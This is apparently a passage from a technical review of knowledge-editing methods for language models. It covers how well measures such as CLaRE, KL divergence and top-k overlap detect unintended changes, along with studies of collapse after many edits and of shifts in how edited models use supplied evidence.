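Above a score of about 0.7, the changes increased sharply but also varied more. Baser and colleagues list pairs with high scores and, in their view, minimal changes. After an edit to Denmark's capital in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Other changes on the list were larger. An edit to Germany's official language in Llama 3 changed the log-probability of Polish as Poland's language by 1.43, which is a fourfold change in probability if the logarithms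 are natural.

Low scores were more reliable, but even rare exceptions add up over a large collection. Suppose 200 of the 11,427 facts score above the threshold for an edit, and 1% of the others also change. The edit would then disturb about 112 facts that CLaRE had rated as safe.

It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from unrelated facts. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of a name doesn't depend on the words that follow. "Queen's Park F.C. is associated with the sport of" and "Queen's Park F.C. is headquartered in" therefore have the same hidden state at "F.C." and get a score of 1. Baser and colleagues report one correlation for all pairs. A separate figure for pairs with different subjects would better test whether CLaRE predicts spillover between them.

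A more demanding test would compare CLaRE with Hu and colleagues' overlap p, which comes directly from ROME's update. The overlap p rescales the keys with C⁻¹, whereas CLaRE takes the cosine of unscaled hidden states. In the last layers of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Hu and colleagues found that most rescaled keys were nearly at right angles to one another, a pattern they could not see in the raw activations. CLaRE may do well because its cosine approximates p, but Baser and colleagues compared it only with GradSim. All five editors they tested belong to the same family, so the results may not hold for fine-tuning or MEND.

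### How far the edit moves the fact

CLaRE gives a pair of facts the same score whatever the new object is. In the formula for ROME's interference, however, the shift is p times the change in the edited fact's value. That change is the same for all the control facts of one edit, so leaving it out doesn't affect their order, but it does matter when comparing different edits.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on artificial facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal representations formed a matching ring. When they used ROME to give an entity a new neighbor, the edit also distorted the representations of entities it didn't target, sometimes destroying the ring completely. The distortion was greater the farther the new neighbor was from the old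 one along the ring. They found similar distortions in pretrained Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week, whose representations also form a ring.

A risk score for a planned edit would therefore need to include the size of the change as well as the overlap. Researchers could calculate both before changing any weights, because ROME computes the new value v′ before it rewrites the table.

Another approach is to measure damage at every distance instead of ranking facts. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, did this for unlearning, which tries to remove a whole topic from a model. They define the average damage at distance x from a topic c as

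R(x) = E[ U(c′) − U′(c′) | d(c, c′) = x ]

where U and U′ are the model's accuracy on another topic c′ before and after unlearning. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 352,961 questions generated from Wikipedia articles. For all eight, accuracy fell most near the topic and for most of them it recovered with distance. But with two methods, TAR and GradDiff, it stayed well below the original model's at every distance. A ranking would miss damage that is spread so evenly. The distances come from a separate embedding model, so the curve describes closeness in meaning and could miss facts that are close only inside Llama 3.

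### Why hand-built neighborhood sets miss these facts

For an edit to Kate Winslet's citizenship, CounterFact's neighborhood prompts would cover only the citizenship of other British people. The set could not include a question about where an actor is buried, however close that question is to the edit inside the model.

In GPT-J, Winslet's citizenship has a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts (11% of the collection), the most of any fact. Baser and colleagues call these facts "affected", but they identified them by similarity score, not by observed changes. Audrey Hepburn's places of burial, birth and death are next on their list. One cluster in GPT-J contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links join facts about different subjects.

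The risky facts also differ between models. The most connected fact in GPT-2 XL is the name of Spain's head of government, with 296 links, while in Llama 3 it is the name of Poland's, with 89. A hand-built set contains the same questions for every model, so it can't reflect these differences.

Drawing a few questions at random doesn't solve the problem either. If an edit disturbs 100 of the 11,427 facts, ten random questions have only about an 8% chance of including any of them. Choosing the ten highest-scoring facts should find damage much more often, but it is a poor way to estimate how common damage is in the rest of the collection.

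A larger random sample can provide that estimate. If 1,000 randomly chosen facts all stay the same after an edit, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the collection has changed, or roughly 34 of its 11,427 facts. A tester could use CLaRE's highest-scoring facts to look for the worst damage and a random sample to estimate the total. The limit applies only to the collection sampled, which is a small part of the facts a model stores.

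## How scoring rules distort locality results

A locality test needs a rule for deciding which of an edited model's answers have stayed the same. Most papers compare the edited model's output with an answer stored in the dataset, not with the original model's output. In a January 2026 audit of these rules, Liu and colleagues found that an unedited Llama 3 often fails them. They also found edits that changed the model's most likely next word on more than half of the test questions and still raised its locality score.

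### The three usual rules

One of the audit's examples is the question "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with "Hugo Weaving" as the stored answer.

- *Exact match* counts the reply as correct only if the model produces exactly the stored string.
- *Token match* feeds the correct answer to the model piece by piece, a procedure called teacher forcing. At each step, it checks whether the next token of the stored answer is the model's top choice. After the model has read the question and "Hugo", for example, "Weaving" should come first. The score is the share of tokens that pass.
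- *Two-answer comparison* is the rule behind CounterFact's neighborhood score. The stored answer must be more probable than the edit's new object. zsRE has no paired wrong answer, so papers use token match there instead.

The audit finds three faults. First, the model's answer may differ from the dataset's before any edit, so a wrong answer afterwards isn't evidence of damage. Second, a correct answer can have several wordings, and exact match rejects "MIT" if the dataset's answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Third, an answer's opening words can reveal the rest. Once a model has read "Massachusetts", it is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. If each word is one token, a model that would have named the wrong university still scores 75%, because it misses only the first of the four tokens.

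All three rules also reduce each answer or token to a pass or a fail, which discards the size of the change.

### What an unedited model scores

To see how often these faults matter, Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from zsRE. They used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply agreed with the stored answer, then scored the agreeing and disagreeing questions separately. They did the same with CounterFact. The scores are percentages.

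| Dataset | Model and dataset | Share of questions | Exact match | Token match | Two-answer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agree | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 | – |
| | Disagree | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 | – |
| CounterFact | Agree | 51 | 35.7 | – | 97.6 |
| | Disagree | 49 | 0.0 | – | 81.2 |

On zsRE, exact match rejected 99.5% of the answers the judge accepted. The model is trained for conversation and probably replies in full sentences, while the stored answers are bare names and dates.

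Token match barely distinguishes facts the model can recall from facts it can't. If the answers in both groups are about equally long, roughly 65% of the unedited model's score comes from questions where its answer differs from the dataset's. An edit could erase a lot of the model's knowledge without changing that part of the score.

Liu and colleagues attribute the scores in the "disagree" rows to the wording of the answers. For CounterFact, partial knowledge is another possible explanation. A model may assign Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow as the home of a Turkish bank, even if it ranks Istanbul first. Repeating the comparison with a random name in place of the subject's would help separate the two explanations. If the score stayed near 81%, the wording of the answers would be responsible.

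### A changed answer that passes

The two-answer comparison can miss a large change if the probability moves to a third answer. For example, suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the test prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", and the model's vocabulary has only four words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word | Before the edit | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
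| Paris | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Lyon | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Milan | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Both edits pass, because "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome". But after edit B, the model says that the Louvre is in Milan. The KL divergence from the original distribution, using natural logarithms, is

edit A: 0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.09

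edit B: 0.80 ln(0.80/0.10) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 1.59

By this measure, edit B changed the distribution about 17 times as much as edit A, but the two-answer comparison gives both the same score.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

The audit proposes dropping the stored answers and measuring how far the model has moved from its own earlier output. Its baseline is the KL divergence, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used with CounterFact+. Because a divergence of 1.59 means little to most readers, the audit adds a percentage, the top-k overlap:

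overlap_k = |S_k ∩ S′_k| / k

S_k is the set of the k most probable next tokens before the edit, and S′_k is the corresponding set after it. In the Louvre example, edit B has a top-1 overlap of 0% because "Milan" has replaced "Paris" as the most probable token. Its top-2 overlap is 50% because only "Paris" is in both sets. A larger k makes the score less dependent on a single token.

Liu and colleagues tested the measures by varying λ, the strength of MEMIT's preservation penalty. For each of five values of λ, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. All columns except λ and KL divergence are percentages.

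| λ | Exact match | Two-answer comparison | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

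When the penalty was reduced from its strongest setting to its weakest, the change in the first edited layer's output for background keys became almost 2,900 times as large. Over the same range, the score on the two-answer comparison fell by only 2.6 points, while top-1 overlap fell by 21 points.

The two-answer comparison correlates strongly with the penalty, although the audit describes the usual scores as weakly correlated with it. The audit measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The two-answer comparison reached 0.87 on Llama 3, 0.97 on GPT-2 XL and 1.00 on Qwen2.5-7B, so it ranks the settings well. On Qwen, its score also fell sharply, from 85.8% to 68.5%. Its problem on Llama 3 is that the differences in score are too small to notice.

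Token match has a more serious problem, because its score mostly improved as the protection weakened. On zsRE, it rose from 38.5% without editing to 42.9% under the weakest penalty, while top-1 overlap fell to 29.4%. The published τ of 0.60 for token match does not show this direction, because the audit reports correlations without their sign.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is an imperfect standard of comparison. It limits changes inside the model, while the proposed measures record changes in the output. Neither depends on whether an answer is right, so some agreement between them is expected.

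### Editors in reverse order

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of editors. The audit compared ten editors, and the table shows results for four of them on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AdaEdit is a 2025 method from the same family as MEMIT. All columns except KL divergence are percentages.

| Editor | Efficacy | Exact match | Token match | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
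| No edit | 38.1 | 0.2 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 5.1 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 6.8 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 9.9 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 10.0 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |

AdaEdit has the best locality of the four editing methods by token match, and MEMIT has the worst. MEMIT is best by top-1 overlap, while AdaEdit changes the most likely next word on 86% of the questions. All four also score higher than the unedited model on token match, which makes little sense for a measure of damage.

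The edits may have taught the model a style of answering. After 2,000 edits with short zsRE answers, it may start its replies with a name instead of "The", which would explain why exact match rises from 0.2% to 10.0%. If so, some of the lost overlap is a harmless change of format, and token match counts the same change as knowledge.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a good measure should rank editors similarly on different datasets. On Llama 3, the τ between the CounterFact and zsRE rankings was 0.97 with top-1 overlap, 0.75 with KL divergence and −0.09 with the usual scores. But the usual scores use a two-answer comparison on one dataset and token match on the other, so the change of rule may account for some of the disagreement. Exact match, applied to both datasets, gave a τ of 0.28. The advantage of top-1 overlap also varies by model, and its τ on GPT-2 XL was only 0.47.

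### What a before-and-after score leaves out

The audit's measures cover only one position, the first token after the question. If the model's answer changes from "New York" to "New Delhi", top-1 overlap stays at 100% because the first word is the same. If it changes from "MIT" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", top-1 overlap falls to zero although the meaning is the same. According to the audit itself, one position can't capture longer answers or alternative wordings.

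Measuring more positions helps, but results can differ between them. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) propose a fine-tuning method that stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough and penalizes changes to the rest of the distribution. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then measured KL divergence on unrelated prompts, within the prompt and where the model predicts the answer. They also measured how many of the original model's predictions stayed the same. LocFT-BF is another fine-tuning method, and UltraEdit is a recent editor built for long runs of edits.

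| Editor | KL divergence within the prompt | KL divergence at the answer | Predictions preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 | 44.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 | 1.9 |
| UltraEdit | 3.22 | 4.52 | 6.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 | 15.8 |

Lower average divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee that an edit preserves more predictions. AlphaEdit diverged slightly more than UltraEdit, both within the prompt and at the answer, but preserved more than twice as many predictions. The ranking of methods can also depend on where divergence is measured. LocFT-BF diverged less than AlphaEdit within the prompt but about twice as much at the answer.

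KLOD scores best on all three measures. Its lead on the divergences is less surprising because its training objective includes a KL penalty, but the result isn't circular, since the penalty covered the edit prompts and not the unrelated test prompts. Even KLOD changed more than half of the original predictions. Jeong and colleagues warn that token-level locality scores may miss broader changes in behavior.

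None of these measures shows whether a change matters. If the original model gave a wrong date for a battle and the edited model gives the right one, divergence rises just as it would for the opposite change. A tester could use divergence to find the questions where the model's output shifted most, then have a person or a judge model compare the full answers. The tester would still need stored answers, or some other source of truth, to separate damage from improvement.

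### Rankings that change with the model

An earlier benchmark, HalluEditBench, used a before-and-after rule for locality. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 questions that each of three models answered wrongly, and used seven methods to correct the answers. They defined locality as the share of other questions about the edited subject whose answers stayed the same after the edit. After changing a model's answer about who OpenAI's chief scientist is, for example, they might ask who its CEO is.

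The methods included in-context editing, three kinds of fine-tuning (FT-L, FT-M and LoRA) and GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone and stores each correction in a separate lookup table. From worst to best locality, the rankings on two of the models were:

- Llama2-7B: GRACE, MEMIT, ROME, FT-L, in-context editing, LoRA, FT-M
- Mistral-v0.3-7B: FT-L, LoRA, MEMIT, ROME, GRACE, in-context editing, FT-M

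FT-M came first in both rankings, but LoRA dropped from second to sixth. Kendall's τ between the two was 0.14. Subject area also mattered. On questions about business, FT-L preserved about 60% of answers on Llama2-7B and almost none on Mistral. In-context editing on Llama3-8B preserved nearly 80% of answers about places but only about 50% of those about art.

These results complicate the audit's argument from stable rankings. Even without stored answers, the editors ranked differently from one model to the next, so the scoring rule isn't always the cause of an unstable ranking, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

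Efficacy didn't predict locality either. The general order for efficacy, from worst to best, was FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing, GRACE. The τ between this order and the locality order is −0.24 on Llama2-7B and 0.24 on Mistral, and with only seven methods, neither is distinguishable from zero. GRACE corrected the most errors but had the worst locality on Llama2-7B. FT-M had the best locality, with relatively low efficacy.

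### Edit success under ordinary question answering

Locality scores are hard to interpret if the efficacy scores beside them are inflated. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested for this inflation with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. They edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, one edit at a time. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7B-chat, while the usual scoring gives roughly 96%.

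Across three models, the same QAEdit edits had an average success rate of 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under ordinary question answering, so the choice of questions explains little of the gap. Yang and colleagues identified four differences between the two procedures and tested them on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above and gives the percentage of successful edits.

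| Test procedure | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Put an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Stop feeding in the correct answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a model judge the answer instead of counting tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

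For FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the largest drop is in the last row. The usual procedure cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next. In one case, an edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that it ended at noon on April 2nd.

The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, removing the correct answer from the input lowered ROME's score by less than two points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by almost 48. Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't stop, not because it gets the fact wrong. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. A user would find that reply poor, but it does contain the new answer.

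The usual scoring also inflated locality. After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, WISE's locality score was 74.3% under the usual procedure and 10.4% under ordinary question answering. FT-M's scores were 12.7% and 0.4%.

GRACE scored 100% for locality under both procedures, but only 2.2% of its edits worked under ordinary question answering, so it is another method that preserves answers by changing very little. Its locality score may also depend on the choice of questions. Yang and colleagues used unrelated zsRE questions, whereas HalluEditBench used questions about the edited subject, and GRACE ranked last there on Llama2-7B. GRACE applies a stored correction when a query is similar enough to an edited one, which is more likely for a question about the same subject.

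### Negation and fact-checking

A model can also give the new answer without having learned the new fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), largely the same group that produced the audit, tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding "not" to the edit, the test prompt, or both. In each column name, the first letter shows whether the edit is positive (P) or negative (N), and the second shows the same for the test prompt. Every sentence in the paper's example begins "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux", and the table shows how each one ends.

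| Column | Edit sentence ends with | Test prompt ends with | "English" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | "is English" | "is" | Right |
| PN | "is English" | "is not" | Wrong |
| NN | "is not English" | "is not" | Right |
| NP | "is not English" | "is" | Wrong |

Every column except the last shows how often the model gives the edit's object, here "English". High scores are good in PP and NN and bad in PN and NP. The paper calls the difference between a good column and a bad one rectified efficacy, and the last column averages the four possible differences, each taken as good minus bad. The results are for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, scored by exact match.

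| Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP | Average rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |

On CounterFact, a model edited to state that Darrieux's language is *not* English would usually generate text saying that it is. This may be because "not" comes after the subject's name, so the edited layer produces the same vector at the name with or without it. Only later layers can take the negation into account, and a strong push towards "English" may outweigh it. Qin and colleagues saw the same failure when an edit to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship also changed the negated sentence.

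The paper's claim that all nine editors it tested collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On WikiCounterfact, a similar set of false facts, Llama 3 gave the wrong answer to the negated prompt (PN) in fewer than 9% of cases after editing with any of the nine. The negation results also omit the unedited model. If the unedited Llama 3 often completes "is not" with "French", some of the failure is a general weakness with negation that editing didn't cause.

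For the fact-checking test, Liu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement and prompted the edited model to label it true or false. The efficacy column (Eff) is the exact-match score on the original prompt, the same as PP. The accuracy column (Acc) is the share of statements the edited model labeled true, excluding cases in which the unedited model gave neither answer or the model answered "true" both before and after the edit.

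When MEMIT edited Llama 3 on CounterFact, efficacy on the original prompt was 98.2%, but accuracy on the fact-checking test was 64.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 93.4% and 37.3%. Most other editors showed similar gaps, though a few with low efficacy on Qwen scored higher on the fact-checking test than on the original prompt.

The strict fact-checker role in the prompt may make the model more likely to answer "false". Testing two more statements would help to interpret the result. If the model also rejects the old fact, that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, it may be rejecting most statements. If it accepts a third language, such as Spanish, its "true" answers are weak evidence that it has learned the new fact.

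## Changes in behavior that fact tests miss after editing

Early in 2024, two papers showed that repeated edits can damage a model's general abilities. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND and Knowledge Neurons on three models and eight tasks, including summarization and arithmetic reasoning. Performance tended to fall as edits accumulated, and a single Knowledge Neurons edit reduced LLaMA (7B) to almost zero on every task. The paper attributed the decline to the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than about 17% of their original value, and after 15 edits 52% had. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found a slow decline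 followed by a sudden breakdown. With ROME, the breakdown came after 100 to 1,000 edits. A single "disabling edit" triggered it, and the same edit also broke an unedited copy of the model. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits. Two papers from 2026 looked for changes in how an edited model responds even when its scores on standard tests hold up.

### Memory against a supplied document

Many applications give a model documents to answer from, such as search results. If a document contradicts what the model recalls, its answer has to follow one or the other. In the September preprint *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) asked whether a thousand edits change which one the model follows for unedited facts.

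The measurement uses a question q, a passage c and two possible answers. The first, y_mem, is what the unedited model answers without a passage, and y_alt is a rival answer. The score is

M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

Anand then sets the sign so that a positive value favors the passage's answer, and calls the result A. The drift is A after the edits minus A before them, for the same question, passage and answers.

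Suppose a passage puts the Louvre in Lyon. Before editing, the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 10% and "Paris" 80%, so A = ln(0.10/0.80) = −2.08. After a thousand edits to other facts, the probabilities are 30% and 60%, so A = −0.69 and the drift is +1.39. The model still answers "Paris", but by a smaller margin.

Each question comes with four passages. One agrees with the model's memory, and the other three give the same rival answer, presented as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim that appeals to authority without support. Anand scores each type of passage separately because a model that followed every passage would do better on the updates and worse on the false claims.

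In the main experiment, Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test questions shared no subjects with the edits. From 500 questions, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently in three wordings. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two versions of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the original weights. The "gentle" version had more conservative training settings than the "aggressive" one.

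### Why the average hides the change

In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the average drift on false claims was −2.70, which suggests that the model had moved towards its own memory. But it also followed the passage more often. Both could happen because the margins became less spread out, with the standard deviation of A falling from 12.08 to 5.56. Very negative margins moved up and others moved down, which partly canceled out in the average.

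If four facts have A values of −12, −4, 4 and 12 before editing and −6, −2, 2 and 6 afterwards, the average is zero both times, but the standard deviation halves. Anand reports this change as a dispersion ratio, which is 0.5 here.

A smaller spread isn't harmful in itself. In this example, the decisions and the order of the facts from most to least certain are unchanged. A change in that order can be harmful, because a system that declines to answer when it is unsure relies on its correct decisions having the largest margins.

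To test this, Anand ranks the decisions by the size of A, ignoring its sign, and calculates the error rate as the system answers more of them. The area under the resulting curve is called AURC, and lower is better. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong one has the smallest margin, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four decisions are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average 0.06. If it has the largest margin, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 0.52.

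### Editing compared with random damage

The table gives the results on Qwen after 1,000 edits. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The dispersion ratios are for false claims.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Dispersion ratio | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
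| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00 | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised AURC about 20 times as much as noise did. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Every MMLU score is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, small enough to miss a real change of a few points.

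The median drift was −8.47 (towards memory) with gentle LoRA and +1.69 (towards the passage) with MEMIT. AURC rose by about the same amount with both, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to follow the passage.

Any damage to the weights might have this effect, so Anand also added random noise to the same layers at five strengths. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 37.25% but raised AURC by only 0.088. MEMIT raised AURC by more, while leaving MMLU at 60.5%. Weaker noise, which left MMLU at 56.5%, reproduced most of MEMIT's median drift (+1.25) but not its loss of spread. On false claims, MEMIT's dispersion ratio was 0.37 lower than with this noise (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45).

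This control is convincing for MEMIT but less so for gentle LoRA, which roughly tripled perplexity. Only the strongest noise came close, with a perplexity of 26.0, and it raised AURC about 80% as much as gentle LoRA did. If perplexity is the better measure of general damage, that damage could explain most of the LoRA result.

In another control, Anand ran the same editing procedure but trained each edit on a different fact's answer. After 100 edits, this reproduced the entire loss of spread seen with aggressive LoRA, so Anand treats the loss as an artifact of fine-tuning. The published list of Qwen runs includes no such control for gentle LoRA. At 1,000 edits, the mismatched answers wreck the model, so the control no longer helps.

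Gentle LoRA also raised AURC on Mistral-7B, by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three runs that applied the same 1,000 edits in different orders. The noise control stayed close to zero. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size on Mistral is uncertain.

### Adding and removing the weight changes

MEMIT changes one matrix in each of five layers. To find out which changes mattered, Anand saved all five, reloaded the original model and added them in different combinations. With all five, the dispersion ratio was 0.62. With any one alone, it was between 0.97 and 1.03. With any four, it was between 0.79 and 0.85, so removing a single layer's change recovered about half of the lost spread. The effects of the five changes applied separately add up to a loss of only about 0.03, compared with 0.38 when they are applied together.

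These are direct interventions on the weights, so they show that the joint update causes the loss, but not how. A model with only one of the five changes may fail to state most of the new facts, and Anand doesn't report how many edits still worked in the partial models. If some combination of changes keeps the edits and avoids the loss of spread, an editor could aim for it.

### A test with retrieved documents

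The scores above compare two fixed answers, so Anand also checked what the models write when they answer freely from retrieved documents. The collection held a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, plus 600 unrelated ones. A search program picked three documents for each question, and every model received the same three.

The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. This is a stress test because every question came with all three competing documents. Ordinary searches would produce fewer conflicts. Across five saved versions of the edited models, those with a larger rise in AURC had lower accuracy.

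Predicting which facts would fail was harder. AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. For gentle LoRA, the margin after editing had an AUC of 0.70. For MEMIT it was 0.51, worse than the 0.60 from the model's confidence before any edit. The margin can therefore help to choose between edited models, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular answer will fail.

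### Published settings that destroy the model

Three of Anand's five combinations of model and editor fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits with their published settings: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success was still 100% and neighborhood scores looked normal, so all three models would have passed an evaluation that didn't test general ability. Studies in this literature routinely make a thousand edits. Measuring divergence from the original model, as Liu and colleagues propose, might have revealed the damage.

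The AlphaEdit collapse depends on edit order and batch size, which papers rarely vary. With the same edits in two other orders, MMLU was 24.5% and 51.75%. With batches of 200 edits it was 57.5%, and with batches of 50 it was 22.75%. Anand also changed one published setting, estimating the statistics of background keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit depend on these statistics, so the smaller sample may have contributed to the collapse.

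Other tests of AlphaEdit had mixed results. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) extended the number of edits to 10,000 and found a decline at around 5,000 but no catastrophic collapse. GPT-J held up best. *BetaEdit* (2026) explains why some decline is likely. AlphaEdit protects the background keys K₀ by multiplying each weight change by a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. An exact P would protect them through any number of edits, but in practice P is approximate, so each edit slightly changes the outputs for those keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, this leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

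Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced the breakdown to particular directions in the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

in which each term takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and sends it out along uᵢ. In Llama 3, keeping only the largest terms, which made up 5% of the total of the σᵢ, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on a set of language tasks. Guessing would earn some of that. Noise in these dominant directions also did far more harm than equally large noise elsewhere.

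They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in rounds of 100. Performance was stable at first, fell quickly after about 1,000 edits and was almost gone by the end. By then, the dominant directions had rotated nearly 90 degrees from where they started. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each weight change that involves those directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT still had 83.5% efficacy on Llama 3 after 10,000 zsRE edits. This result supports their explanation better than the rotation does, because the rotation could be another symptom of the damage.

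### A search for differences nobody predicted

Anand had to decide in advance which behavior to test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that proposes the behavioral differences itself.

1. Group prompts by topic, and have the original and the changed model write a short answer to each.
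2. For each topic, show GPT-5 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
3. Give a second model, Qwen3-Next, the hypothesis and a new answer without saying which model wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the original model.
4. Calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that an answer from the original model scores higher than one from the changed model.
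5. Keep the hypotheses whose AUC is significantly above 0.5 after a correction for the number tested.

Pope and colleagues used ROME to make ten zsRE edits to Llama 3 (8B), one after another. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where Abel Seyler died, and another gave Tajikistan for Mohammad Naseem. Efficacy and the paraphrase score were both 98.3%, and the neighborhood score was 80.3%.

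The main set of prompts asked whether the model would say certain statements, which were grouped into 135 traits such as agreeableness or a desire for power. The conventional score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and it changed by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points per trait. The pipeline also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia. The results are averages over three runs.

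| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Validated | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona statements | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |

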